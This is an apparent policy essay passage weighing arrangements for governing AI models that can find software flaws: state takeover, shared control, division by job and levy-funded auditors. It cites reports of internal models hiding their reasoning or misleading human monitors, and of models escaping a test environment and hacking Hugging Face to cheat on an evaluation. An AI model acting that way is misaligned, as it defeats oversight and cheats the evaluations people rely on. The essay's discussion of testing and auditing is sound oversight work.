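Suppose a company finishes a general model and learns from testing that it can break into much of the world's common software. An equally capable open-weight model will appear six months later. A model at this level can find 30,000 serious flaws.

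Under shared control, the company tells public testers about the model, the government bars general sale, and software makers get access after a month. Together they repair 5,000 flaws a month. Glasswing's partners found flaws at about that rate, though repairing flaws usually takes longer than finding them. Under the strict division, the state takes over the model, which takes three months. The government laboratory, which has fewer staff and doesn't know the software as well, then gets 2,000 flaws a month repaired.

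| Month | Strict division | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company stops work and reports the model | The company reports the model and testers check it |
| 1 | Officials negotiate over weights, chips and staff | Officials bar general sale; software makers get access |
| 2 | The state moves the weights to a secure site | 5,000 flaws repaired |
| 3 | The laboratory starts searching | 10,000 |
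| 4 | 2,000 flaws repaired | 15,000 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 6 | 6,000; the open-weight model appears | 25,000; the open-weight model appears |

Attackers who download the new model can then look for 24,000 flaws under the strict division and 5,000 under shared control. If the lag were only three months, the figures would be 30,000 and 20,000. If it were seven months, they would be 22,000 and zero.

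Most of the difference comes from the assumptions about the handover and the laboratory's speed. A state would do at least as well if it could take over in a day and work as fast as the software makers. It could prepare by keeping a secure site and cleared staff ready. But it would have to tell software makers about every flaw, and an intelligence agency may want to keep the most useful ones secret.

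The one clear advantage of the strict division is that far fewer people can use the model. Every partner under shared control is another organisation whose employees might misuse their access or have their passwords stolen. A government that feared a hostile state more than criminals might accept slower repairs to reduce that risk.

Repairs don't protect anyone until users install them, and in the meantime they can help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Some power stations and hospitals take much longer than six months to update their software. The numbers in the table therefore make both arrangements look better than they are.

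The company also behaves differently under the two arrangements. Under shared control, it can afford to report what it finds because it can charge software makers for access and later sell a version with safeguards to everyone else. Under the strict division, it loses the model and would probably have to start cutting back on the next one.

### Dividing by job

The alternative is to divide the work by task. Companies train the models, public bodies test them and can veto their release, and nonprofits audit both the companies and the public bodies and publish what they find. Under this arrangement, nobody has to classify a model as civil or military before knowing what it can do. The engineers stay at the companies, and revenue from customers continues to pay for the chips.

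This also fits what each body can do. Ball lists tasks that only a developer can take primary responsibility for, such as checking its training data for security problems and watching for illicit requests. He adds that companies may break antitrust law if they share safety information directly with each other, so they need a third party to pass it on. A public tester could do that. AISI has tested models' hacking ability for three years, so testing by a public body is feasible, and it costs far less than training.

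Bostrom's model of private development also includes a government veto, and the American government exercised something close to one over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June. Even with proper rules and a deadline, a 30-day review would use up a sixth of a six-month head start if software makers had to wait for it, so testers should give defenders access before the review ends.

The arrangement has a serious gap before release. The companies found the weaknesses in encryption with models that nobody outside the companies could use. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. It also reports that OpenAI admitted two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat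 on an evaluation. A veto on release would not have prevented that. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good argument for starting the tests when a company first uses a model on its own systems.

The United States can veto OpenAI's release, but it can't make Z.ai keep its weights private. Z.ai did at first limit GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos, so Chinese developers may have reasons of their own to be careful. Without an agreement with China, though, an American veto only gives defenders some extra months to prepare.

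The public body may also have interests of its own. The government that would test Claude on the public's behalf also wants to use it in war, and is unlikely to veto its own use of Maven. Dividing the work by job therefore leaves military uses without an independent check unless a court or legislature can inspect them, because the supplier may not know about them and the auditors won't have clearance.

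Public testers can also come under pressure to stay silent. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run by the US standards agency and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. The agency never published the report. People familiar with the matter said this was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. One of them said publishing similar work had also been very difficult under Biden. This is the best reason to have nonprofit auditors with a right to publish that neither the agency nor the developer can take away.

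### Who lets the auditors in and who pays them

Auditors today can test and publish most freely when a model's weights are open. SaferAI could test GLM-5.2 and publish embarrassing results without asking Z.ai for permission. Testing Mythos required Anthropic's permission, and a developer that dislikes an auditor's last report can be slow to answer the next request. Auditors therefore have the most trouble getting access to the models that most need an independent audit.

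Competitors can fill some of the gap, because they have the skill and a motive to look for problems. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* noted that Anthropic's report found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that. Its warning about Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is harder to judge, because Z.ai gives away the kind of product that Anthropic sells. The test results may be accurate, but an outsider would want SaferAI or AISI to repeat the tests.

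An auditor paid by developers depends on them for income as well as access. If it has four clients that pay equally, one harsh report could cost it a quarter of its income. Funding auditors through donations avoids this, but many donors to AI safety have worked at the leading developers or own shares in them.

A small levy on developers' spending would be better. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending on computing, a levy of 0.1% would raise about $40 million a year from that company alone, more than LawZero had when it started. A public body could collect the money and assign auditors at random, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Congress would have to pass a law to create the levy, and the same law could give auditors access to models before release and protect their right to publish. The law would still have to let auditors delay publication while software makers repaired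 a flaw, and someone would have to decide when the delay should end.
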